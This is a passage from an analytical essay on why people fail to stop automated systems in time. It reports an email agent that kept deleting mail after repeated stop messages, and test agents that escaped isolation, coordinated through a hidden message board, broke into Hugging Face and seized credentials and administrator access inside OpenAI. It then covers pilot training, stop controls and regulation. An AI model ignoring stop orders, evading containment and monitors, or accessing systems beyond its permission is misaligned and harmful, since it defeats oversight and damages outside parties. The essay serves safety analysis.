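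Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshots. The conversation showed the agent's commands as it worked. One command, labelled a "nuclear option", would discard every email in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later she told it not to do that. At 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to delete email. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later telling the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*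 reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue knew within about a minute that she wanted the agent to stop, and she had full authority to stop it, but she could not do so without reaching another machine. The programmers in Anthropic's usage data, by contrast, could interrupt their agent at any point. Yue's remark about defusing a bomb suggests alarm, but she acted quickly and did not freeze.

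The wording of her messages may have been part of the problem. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for a version published shortly afterwards list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among newly recognised stop phrases. This suggests that the earlier version had treated both as ordinary messages, although the notes do not mention Yue. Even the new version required a message to contain only the stop phrase, so an operator in a hurry could easily add a few words and fail to trigger the stop.

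In replies quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, Yue said she had made a "rookie mistake" by becoming overconfident after the agent had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox". Her trust had a reasonable basis, but she had not tested the agent on an inbox as large as her real one. Drivers who limited Tesla's software to familiar stretches of road were guarding against the same kind of mistake.

She believed that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. She thought this had removed her instruction to wait. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. Her explanation could still be right, because she had reminded the agent of the instruction when she asked about it. Logs of what remained in the conversation during the deletions would be better evidence than the agent's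 apology.

If Yue was right, the agent could lose her requirement for approval without warning her because it was only a sentence in the conversation, and she had no approval request to reject before the deletions began. Claude Code's permission requests do not have this weakness because they come from a permission system that checks each action before it runs.

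## AI companies deciding whether to stop their own systems

Summer Yue could stop her email agent by running to one computer. A company that tests AI agents may run tens of thousands of them at once, and the people who notice a problem may be unable to stop the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen some of the same behaviour about six weeks earlier.

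### The test and the evidence about it

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI model must attack software through a particular flaw. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to contain them. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. But they could use an internal server that supplied software packages, and they began leaving messages for each other on it.

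Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among them. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible, and many looked for a way to cheat.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the main record of what staff did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view of the agents. The researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

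They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The questions they had agreed with OpenAI covered the agents but not the company's safeguards or its own investigation. Almost all their data came from 7 July or later, after staff had made two of the most important decisions, so nearly everything known about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
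|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the package server | No known response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders traced an alert to a running test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests |
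| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 9–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Continued to act inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
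| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and related models |

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI has published very little about the first warning. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting internet access they should not have had. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told. The agents were in training runs at the time, some of which allowed limited internet access, so forbidden access may not have stood out. The team may also have reported what it saw to someone who did nothing. These two explanations would call for different remedies.

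The second warning is more revealing because staff investigated it. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an unusual scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

By then, people had noticed the problem and worked out a good deal of what it was. The delay came mainly from the decision, for which OpenAI gives no reason. There are four plausible explanations:

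- The responders may have lacked an important fact. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the previous evening, but OpenAI's account first mentions evidence of this in connection with the investigation of 5 July.
- They may have taken the behaviour for normal test activity. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a network scan during a run could look like an agent doing its job in a slightly wrong place.
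- They may have lacked the authority to stop the run. OpenAI writes that they "advised", which suggests that someone else made the decision, and it has since promised to clarify who can pause or end such activity.
- They may have thought a stop would cost too much. Ending the run would have lost test results, but OpenAI does not mention anyone raising this.

The second explanation seems the most likely, because the responders had traced the scan to a test of hacking ability, which gave them an innocent reason for it and may even have reassured them. This explanation also requires that they trusted the isolation around the test, since an agent that attacks the wrong machine inside a sealed network does limited harm. If they did, this was overtrust, but nobody has published what they thought about the isolation.

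OpenAI released two accounts of the incident on 26 August and accepted more fault in one than in the other. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary for a wider audience, says that they "should" have done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

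### Repairing the server and restarting the tests

The agents' heavy use of the package server made it fail late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

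This intervention was prompt, but it dealt with a broken server and a software flaw, not with agents that kept trying to get out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Yet a team at the company had seen the board in May, and the responders on 27 June had also identified it.

After Lion Air 043, the captain similarly left the most useful facts out of his report to the engineer. On the Royal Majesty, by contrast, the second officer heard the lookouts' reports but did not act on them. OpenAI's leaders apparently never received equivalent reports, so their decision to restart the tests is weak evidence that they were reluctant to stop.

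Rebuilding the server erased the message board as a side effect. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new board running that afternoon. The quick restart could reflect pressure to get test results, or just a belief that the fault was fixed, but OpenAI has not published its reasons.

### Eleven days without an alert

From 8 July until 19 July, OpenAI's staff apparently did not know what the agents were doing. The problem was late detection, not unwillingness to stop the system. The company already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly for training runs and internal programming agents, and they did not cover these tests.

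OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this type of behaviour after studying the incident, then tested them on the same incident, so the result may overstate how well they would detect a new case. An alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, and the people who investigated on 27 June did not stop it.

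Hugging Face stopped the intrusion from its side. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents first acted against Hugging Face at 02:28 on 9 July and last acted at 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team cut network access. OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July, when the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's working systems. The two companies probably counted from different events.

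Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, so it probably cut off the agents within a day of noticing them. The decision was easier for Hugging Face than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face saw an unknown intruder on its own servers and had no results to lose by shutting it out. OpenAI's responders had seen agents from the same kind of test two weeks earlier and knew whose they were.

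Hugging Face was also slow to notice the agents, which had been active for about four days. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that weekend alerts had been slower, though Hugging Face does not say so outright.

OpenAI did not at first recognise its own agents in the disclosure, and it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. The disclosure described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on security research tools, which was a weak clue because many organisations use them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it sent Hugging Face some stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite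 detail of the affair.

### From the alert to the stop on 19 July

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 on 19 July and was about unusual activity on the company's own network. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

Meanwhile, the agents had begun reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage by 14:43. They took full control of one of the underlying machines at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, so a faster response on 19 July could have protected only OpenAI.

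It is unclear how much of the delay was hesitation, because OpenAI wrote in its timeline only that staff "later" connected the alert to ExploitGym, without giving the time. If they made the connection at 17:30, they spent the whole delay diagnosing the problem and then stopped the tests almost at once. If they made it at 13:00, they spent more than four hours deciding or preparing to act.

The timing may also have mattered. The alert reached OpenAI at 05:03 on a Sunday in San Francisco, where it is headquartered, and the stop began at 10:37 local time. The server had also failed on a weekend, late on US Independence Day. OpenAI may have been short of staff, but this is only a guess because it has not said how many people were on duty or where they were.

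OpenAI took much longer to stop all the systems than to decide to stop them. Responders had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but OpenAI did not report shutting down the whole family of research models until 23 July. It ended all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. Some of the delay was deliberate, because investigators wanted to preserve evidence. But OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, which suggests that responders in July had no quick way to do so.

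OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The stop on 19 July took 334 minutes. More importantly, the rule makes stopping the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The rule would have changed that decision only if the alert had counted as one of the most serious, and a network scan during a hacking test might not have.

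### The pause in August

In its first pauses, straight after the incident, OpenAI suspended the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI then announced a larger pause. The company had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until at least 26 August.

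To justify the pause, OpenAI cited the incident itself and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's own rules require its strictest safeguards for models at this level. The company concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach that level.

OpenAI did not name the person or committee that ordered the pause. Its technical report describes a Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety. The report identifies both as reviewers of the repairs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the safety staff asked for the pause or the leaders proposed it themselves.

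The pause was also only partial. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on products for customers. OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure environments first, and restarted other work as it met the new requirements. A partial pause costs less than a complete one, which may make a company more willing to begin it, but its safety depends on the company correctly identifying which work is dangerous. Before July, OpenAI had put its closest monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the tests that led to the incident.

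### The pause in September

In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

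In both May and September, OpenAI's staff learned that an agent had reached the internet without permission. The company continued training in May but stopped training its best models in September. By then the models were probably more capable, and OpenAI had new rules and closer monitoring. Staff also knew what such an event could lead to, and another attack on an outside company would have been much harder to excuse. The information about the agent's behaviour was similar both times, so the change probably came mostly from how people interpreted it and what they expected to happen next.

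During the pause, OpenAI had groups of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes more effort, and the agents in July had worked on their tasks for days.

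OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume, and announced the restart about three weeks after it happened. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. The findings may not describe the systems as they were in October. Outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI, which wanted to restart, to know whether the restart was safe.

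### Competition and the cost of stopping

OpenAI has said that its response to the incident came at "great cost" and delayed its most advanced research, but it has released few figures. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure includes two weeks' lost training, which matters more to a company racing to release its next model.

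A company that stops while its rivals continue alone bears the losses from the delay. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. That expectation can weaken the case for stopping, because the danger would arrive anyway and the company would have lost its lead. It also strengthens the case for taking time to build defences, which is the conclusion OpenAI draws.

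Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a good sign. She argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that this need not mean a delay of fixed length (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Axios was less confident, and wrote that nothing guarantees OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic will take enough time. It expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

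Toner's approach avoids an arbitrary deadline, but it gives the company more room to decide that it has done enough. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard". The promise depends on the company's own judgement of what is sufficient, and competition could have its greatest influence on that judgement. A leader under pressure could accept slightly weaker evidence that the safeguards work, and so continue without openly breaking the promise.

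Axios also lists recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. Such departures could leave fewer people to argue for stopping a system, but the list does not show why they left or what they would have advised.

Competition is a weaker explanation for what happened in June. The on-call staff were considering one test, and halting it would have been a minor loss compared with halting the training of a new flagship model. On the published evidence, poor communication and a mistaken idea of what was normal explain the early failures better. Market pressure could have contributed to both by leaving people too busy to follow up a strange result, but nobody has shown this.

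A needless stop would have hurt OpenAI, but much of the harm from failing to stop fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision. On the Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, the people who silenced alarms shared the danger. Hugging Face was not the only outsider affected. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, although by late July it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face incident.

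### How little is known about the staff

OpenAI's technical report does not describe what any employee feared or trusted, and it includes no interviews with the on-call staff or messages between them. Wijk and colleagues spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers, but the conversations were about the agents' behaviour and the data. The published record therefore includes what an agent wrote to itself while attacking Hugging Face, but no explanation of why a person let the test continue on 27 June.

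Investigators of the older accidents had better evidence of what people were thinking and feeling. The officers of the Royal Majesty and the crew of the Deepwater Horizon testified, and recorders preserved what the Lion Air pilots said. Even that evidence left their states of mind uncertain, and the uncertainty is far greater at OpenAI. The on-call staff may have feared blame for halting a colleague's test, or they may have felt calm because they trusted the isolation, and they would have given the same advice in either case.

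The messages responders exchanged on 27 June and the instructions they had for stopping a run would help distinguish between these explanations, as would interviews by someone whose findings OpenAI could not edit. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

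## Training, authority and stop controls that have been tried

Under a new OpenAI rule, responders should normally pause an activity after the most serious alerts. This helps people who are unsure whether to act, but does less for those who are startled, expect blame for a needless stop or cannot find the right control. Organisations have tried other remedies for these obstacles, and the evidence is best for startle because researchers can surprise pilots in a simulator and compare those who had special training with those who did not. Evidence on blame is weaker, and most rules about stopping AI systems are too new to have shown any effect.

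### Training with unpredictable events

Simulator exercises often fail to surprise pilots. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots for *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. Some said they were not easily startled in a simulator because they expected something to go wrong and sometimes knew the scenario in advance.

*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) tested whether less predictable practice would help pilots respond to surprises. Twenty pilots learned to handle control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. They all practised the same responses, ten in an unpredictable, varied way and ten in a fixed, predictable way. All 20 then faced a surprise scenario in which they had to apply what they had learned to a new problem.

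The unpredictable group took longer to identify failures during practice but did better in the surprise scenario. According to PsyPost (2018), they used the throttle and airspeed more effectively. The training took only half an hour of flight time, according to *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment.

This is good evidence that the benefit can carry over to an event pilots have not practised. It doesn't show that the benefit lasts, because the test followed the practice. The pilots who learned more looked slower during practice, so an instructor who judged the groups by those sessions would have picked the wrong method.

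*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes a larger study by Mike Gillen, an airline captain who tested 40 two-pilot crews from a major US airline. About half of the crews had a briefing and one hour of simulator practice. They learned to call out the same steps in any confusing emergency: set the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings, and only then analyse the problem and choose what to do.

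Half the crews flew a scenario resembling Air France 447, in which ice disabled the airspeed sensors and the automatic flight system at high altitude. The others got a landing gear warning while running low on fuel. Gillen graded each crew from 1 to 5, where 3 was the US standard for an airline pilot.

| Scenario | Untrained crews | Average grade | Trained crews | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
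| Iced sensors at high altitude | 9 | 2.67 | 11 | 3.72 |
| Landing gear warning with limited fuel | 10 | 2.60 | 10 | 3.70 |

The difference is about one and a half standard deviations in each scenario, which is very large for an hour's practice. The steps suit a frightened pilot because they keep most aircraft flying safely for a while, whatever the fault is. The first officer of Air France 447 would have lowered the nose if he had followed them.

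The size of the effect may partly reflect how Gillen measured it. A crew that had just rehearsed certain steps would look orderly to a grader who knew those steps, and Jackman does not mention whether the graders knew which crews had trained. All the crews eventually recovered, including the untrained ones. Gillen said that research should examine whether the training works over longer intervals.

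### Methods for pausing before acting

Other methods aim to slow pilots down so they do not act on a wrong first impression. *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) tested a procedure called COOL ("calm down, observe, outline, lead"). Pilots take a breath and relax, read out the main instruments, analyse the problem, and make a plan.

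Pilots who had learned COOL made significantly better decisions than the comparison group, but their immediate responses were significantly worse. They sometimes began the procedure when they should have been dealing with the aircraft. A pause therefore helps pilots work out what is wrong but may harm their control in the first few seconds. A breathing exercise would have been dangerous for the pilots in Martin's missed-approach experiment, who had three or four seconds before they had to climb.

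Researchers in Delft then shortened the procedure to "aviate, breathe, check", so that flying the aircraft came first. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports a test with 25 airline pilots, 13 of whom learned the new version. After sudden upsets, pilots used it more often than pilots in the earlier study had used COOL. The training had no significant effect on flying performance, stress or mental effort, though with groups this small, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. Pilots are more willing to use the new version, but it lacks the evidence of better decisions that supported COOL.

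The ten pilots Vlaskamp's team interviewed had learned a related method that their airline has taught since 2017. It has five steps: announce a "reset", press back into the seat, breathe slowly, tense and relax the muscles, and check on the other pilot. All ten liked the method. One said that after using it, the crew noticed a warning light they had missed.

Few of them performed all five steps. They valued checking on a colleague most, and one crew member learned from this check that the other pilot believed the whole event was his fault. Hardly anyone used the muscle exercise. Halldale's *First Look* similarly reports that pilots used the seat and muscle steps significantly less than the others, and that several found the method too long.

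Adrenaline made the pilots want to act at once. The more stressed people are, the more they need the method and the harder they find it to begin, which Vlaskamp and colleagues call the startle paradox. Some pilots also hesitated to admit they were startled because they feared looking incompetent, and one described "a bit of a tough-guy culture". Having each pilot check on the other partly avoids both problems because the startled pilot does not have to recognise or admit the reaction, but a night-shift operator alone in a control room has nobody to do this.

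These interviews are the only evidence here from real flights, but they have obvious weaknesses. Seven of the ten pilots were instructors, so they may have had a better opinion of the method than most, and nobody compared them with pilots who had never learned it. Some described being badly affected by an event but said they had not used the reset because they "weren't really surprised". Their accounts suggest that pilots remember parts of the method years after an airline introduces it, but not that it makes them fly better.

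### Who may stop work, and who does

A person who stays calm may still think that stopping the system is somebody else's job, so many companies give every worker the right to stop unsafe work. Transocean gave workers this right on the Deepwater Horizon, but nobody used its safety stoppage procedure in the weeks before the blowout.

Giving people the right to stop a machine may not be enough to make them do it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area transit station and became trapped, his shirt tightening around his throat. Anyone present was allowed to press the marked stop button. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the button until a transit employee arrived. He died ten days later.

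The riders needed no permission or technical knowledge to stop the escalator. Some may not have understood how serious his condition was, and those who tried to help may not have noticed the button. They were also passers-by with no duty to supervise the escalator. A trained operator is more likely to know where the control is, but usually has more to lose from using it.

Airline pilots are trained and authorized to abandon a landing, and airlines generally require them to do so, in what is called a go-around, if the aircraft is unstable at a set height, for instance because it is too fast or too high. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for going around, so fear of a reprimand cannot fully explain this.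 Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, and crews learn from them that continuing is fine. The rig workers who silenced gas detectors had similarly learned from years of false alarms that a warning usually didn't mean danger.

The 3% figure doesn't show whether no-punishment policies work, because the rate might be even lower without them. A fair test would compare similar crews before and after an airline introduced such a policy. It would also have to count unnecessary go-arounds, since each one uses fuel and puts the aircraft back into busy airspace.

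Rank can also keep people quiet. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline about times they had not raised safety concerns. Their reasons included fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and pressure to keep the operation moving. Captains stayed silent less often than their subordinates.

Airlines try to counter this with crew resource management training, in which crews practise sharing information and questioning one another, whatever their rank. *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the review could not establish whether the training had made operations safer. Accidents are so rare that an airline could run an effective course for decades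 without seeing a clear change in its accident record.

Speaking up also works only if the other person responds. The lookouts on the Royal Majesty reported what they saw, and the second officer did nothing. On the Deepwater Horizon, Pleasant went ahead after the captain told him not to. Training in speaking up would not have helped much in either case, but a clear rule about when a subordinate may act without agreement could have helped on the Royal Majesty.

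### The moral crumple zone

Operators who fear being blamed after an accident have some reason to expect it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a common outcome in which operators take the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had limited control. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations that built it.

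Her main examples are the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447. In both, people and automation shared control, but much of the attention afterwards fell on the people nearest the controls. Two accidents described earlier partly fit this pattern. The cruise line released the Royal Majesty's second officer although the company shared the blame, and gCaptain expected the press to be similarly unfair to the Deepwater Horizon's bridge crew.

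Elish's argument concerns responsibility after a failure, and her cases do not show that expecting blame changes what operators do during one. If it does, the effect could depend on what they expect to be blamed for. An operator who expects punishment only for missing a real fault has reason to stop early, while one who expects it only for needless stops has reason to wait. An operator who expects it in both cases risks punishment either way, and may try to pass the decision to someone else. The Deepwater Horizon captain's request for permission is consistent with this, but confusion about who was in command explains it at least as well.

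The idea can make any criticism of an operator look unfair. After the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash, for example, Ethiopia's investigators blamed only Boeing, and the NTSB objected that they had not examined the crew's performance enough. Investigators can guard against both blaming operators unfairly and excusing them too easily by asking what the operator could realistically have done. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, notes that human intervention offers limited protection when people lack the information, time or authority to act. If a company appoints someone to watch a system without providing these, that person mainly serves to take the blame when it fails.

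### Interrupting a system without shutting it down

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a book chapter posted as a preprint in July, Herrmann (2026) argues that operators also avoid emergency stop buttons when restarting the system is slow and expensive. Instead, he argues, they let a doubtful process continue or find an unofficial way around it. He proposes a temporary intervention as a third option.

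Herrmann's clearest example is the automatic brake on a truck. It can brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers turn it off near junctions and then forget to turn it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the brake for a preset time. The system would stay active in the background, resume by itself and signal that it had done so.

Interventions can also require more skill. A driver whose car is parking itself could pause it while a group of children passes, steer around an obstacle by hand, or change how close the car may come to a tree for that one maneuver. Herrmann sorts such actions into six levels by how much planning they take. At the most demanding level, the operator adjusts several connected systems and has to anticipate how changing one will affect the others.

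The proposal addresses two of the fears that hold operators back, because a reversible pause does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary and is less likely to make things worse. But Herrmann derived the six levels from a psychological theory, not from experiments, and he says no empirical studies have yet established what such controls need. Nobody has shown that operators would use a pause button earlier than a stop button.

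Automatic resumption is the riskiest part of a temporary intervention. The trim switches of the 737 MAX worked somewhat like such an intervention, because MCAS could resume soon after the pilot released them. The fault persisted, so the captain of Lion Air 610 had to keep using them. Herrmann also suggests that a system might end an intervention that it classifies as dangerous. A faulty sensor could cause the system to misclassify a correct intervention and take control back from the operator. Automatic resumption suits a truck brake that works properly except near junctions. For an undiagnosed fault, it would be safer to keep the system paused until a person restarts it.

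*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. The robot may first need to put the load down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of controls for AI agents, from slowing and pausing them to isolating and finally terminating them. It also recommends placing these controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot tamper with them. Summer Yue's typed instructions to stop lacked this separation because they went to the email agent as part of the conversation.

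### Stopping now or waiting for a diagnosis

An operator who is unsure about a fault has to weigh the losses that stopping will cause against those that waiting might cause.

A chemical plant operator sees a strange pressure reading. Stopping the plant would cost \$40,000 in lost production, whether or not the fault is real. Diagnosing the reading would take ten minutes. If the fault is real, there is a 10% chance that it will cause a \$2 million accident before the diagnosis is ready. If there is no accident in that time, the operator learns that the fault is real and stops the plant then. If the reading was false, waiting costs nothing.

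Let $p$ be the probability that the fault is real, $q$ the chance that a real fault causes an accident during the wait, $H$ the cost of the accident and $S$ the cost of stopping. The expected cost of waiting is:

$$C_{\text{wait}} = p\,[\,qH + (1-q)S\,]$$

With these numbers, the part in brackets is \$200,000 plus \$36,000, or \$236,000. Stopping at once is cheaper if $p$ is above 40,000 divided by 236,000, or about 17%. The operator should therefore stop even when the reading is probably false, as long as the chance that it is real is above about 17%.

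Suppose the operator can also pause the plant for ten minutes at a cost of \$5,000. The pause removes the danger during the diagnosis, and the operator pays for a full stop only if the fault turns out to be real.

| Probability that the fault is real | Stop now | Wait | Pause and diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | \$40,000 | \$2,360 | \$5,400 |
| 10% | \$40,000 | \$23,600 | \$9,000 |
| 25% | \$40,000 | \$59,000 | \$15,000 |
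| 90% | \$40,000 | \$212,400 | \$41,000 |

Pausing is the cheapest choice when $p$ is between about 3% and 87%. This is the strongest argument for Herrmann's third option, because an operator who can pause does not need a good estimate of $p$. The advantage depends on the pause making the plant safe. If pausing only halved the chance of an accident, its expected cost at a $p$ of 25% would rise to \$39,500, almost the same as stopping.

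Fear of blame can lead an operator to wait when stopping would be better for the company. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a stop is needed and no pause is available, but the operator expects a reprimand for a needless stop and dreads it as much as a \$30,000 loss. The expected reprimand adds \$22,500 to the cost of stopping as the operator sees it, raising it from \$40,000 to \$62,500. Waiting, at \$59,000, now looks better to the operator, although the company would still be better off if the plant stopped. The operator might also expect blame for an accident, but the chance of one during the wait is only 2.5%, compared with a 75% chance that the stop is needless.

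*RESCUE* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots that can abandon a failing attempt and start again. Its break-even false-alarm rate is the cost saved by ending failed attempts early, divided by the extra cost of interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. If false alarms are rarer than this, stopping at each alarm is worthwhile. The method covers the cost of completing a task, so it would need another term for injuries or damage. These are also the hardest to estimate, and a small change in $q$ or $H$ can reverse the decision. Companies would do better to calculate a simple threshold for operators beforehand than to expect them to do the calculation during an alarm.

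### What laws and guidance ask of people

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rule about the person supervising a system. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure and bring them to a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

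These duties match several of the obstacles well, but they do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

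Perez criticises the Act for not specifying what counts as a safe state, what evidence justifies a suspension, or what conditions must be met before restarting. The Act also gives no public authority the power to use the stop control. An overseer could therefore have a working stop button without knowing when the employer expects them to press it.

British guidance is more practical but not binding. On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents after several incidents of unintended activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*, the NCSC advises that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly.

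According to DIGIT, the NCSC distinguishes between systems where people approve each action, systems where people watch and can intervene, and systems that run without human review. For riskier uses, it wants named people to be responsible for what an agent does, supported by real-time monitoring. Its earlier guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, told organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it. Deciding this in advance would have answered the question that the rig's captain and installation manager had to settle while the rig was burning.

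The United States has no federal law that sets out how to stop a running AI system. Perez describes three proposals, none of which has become law:

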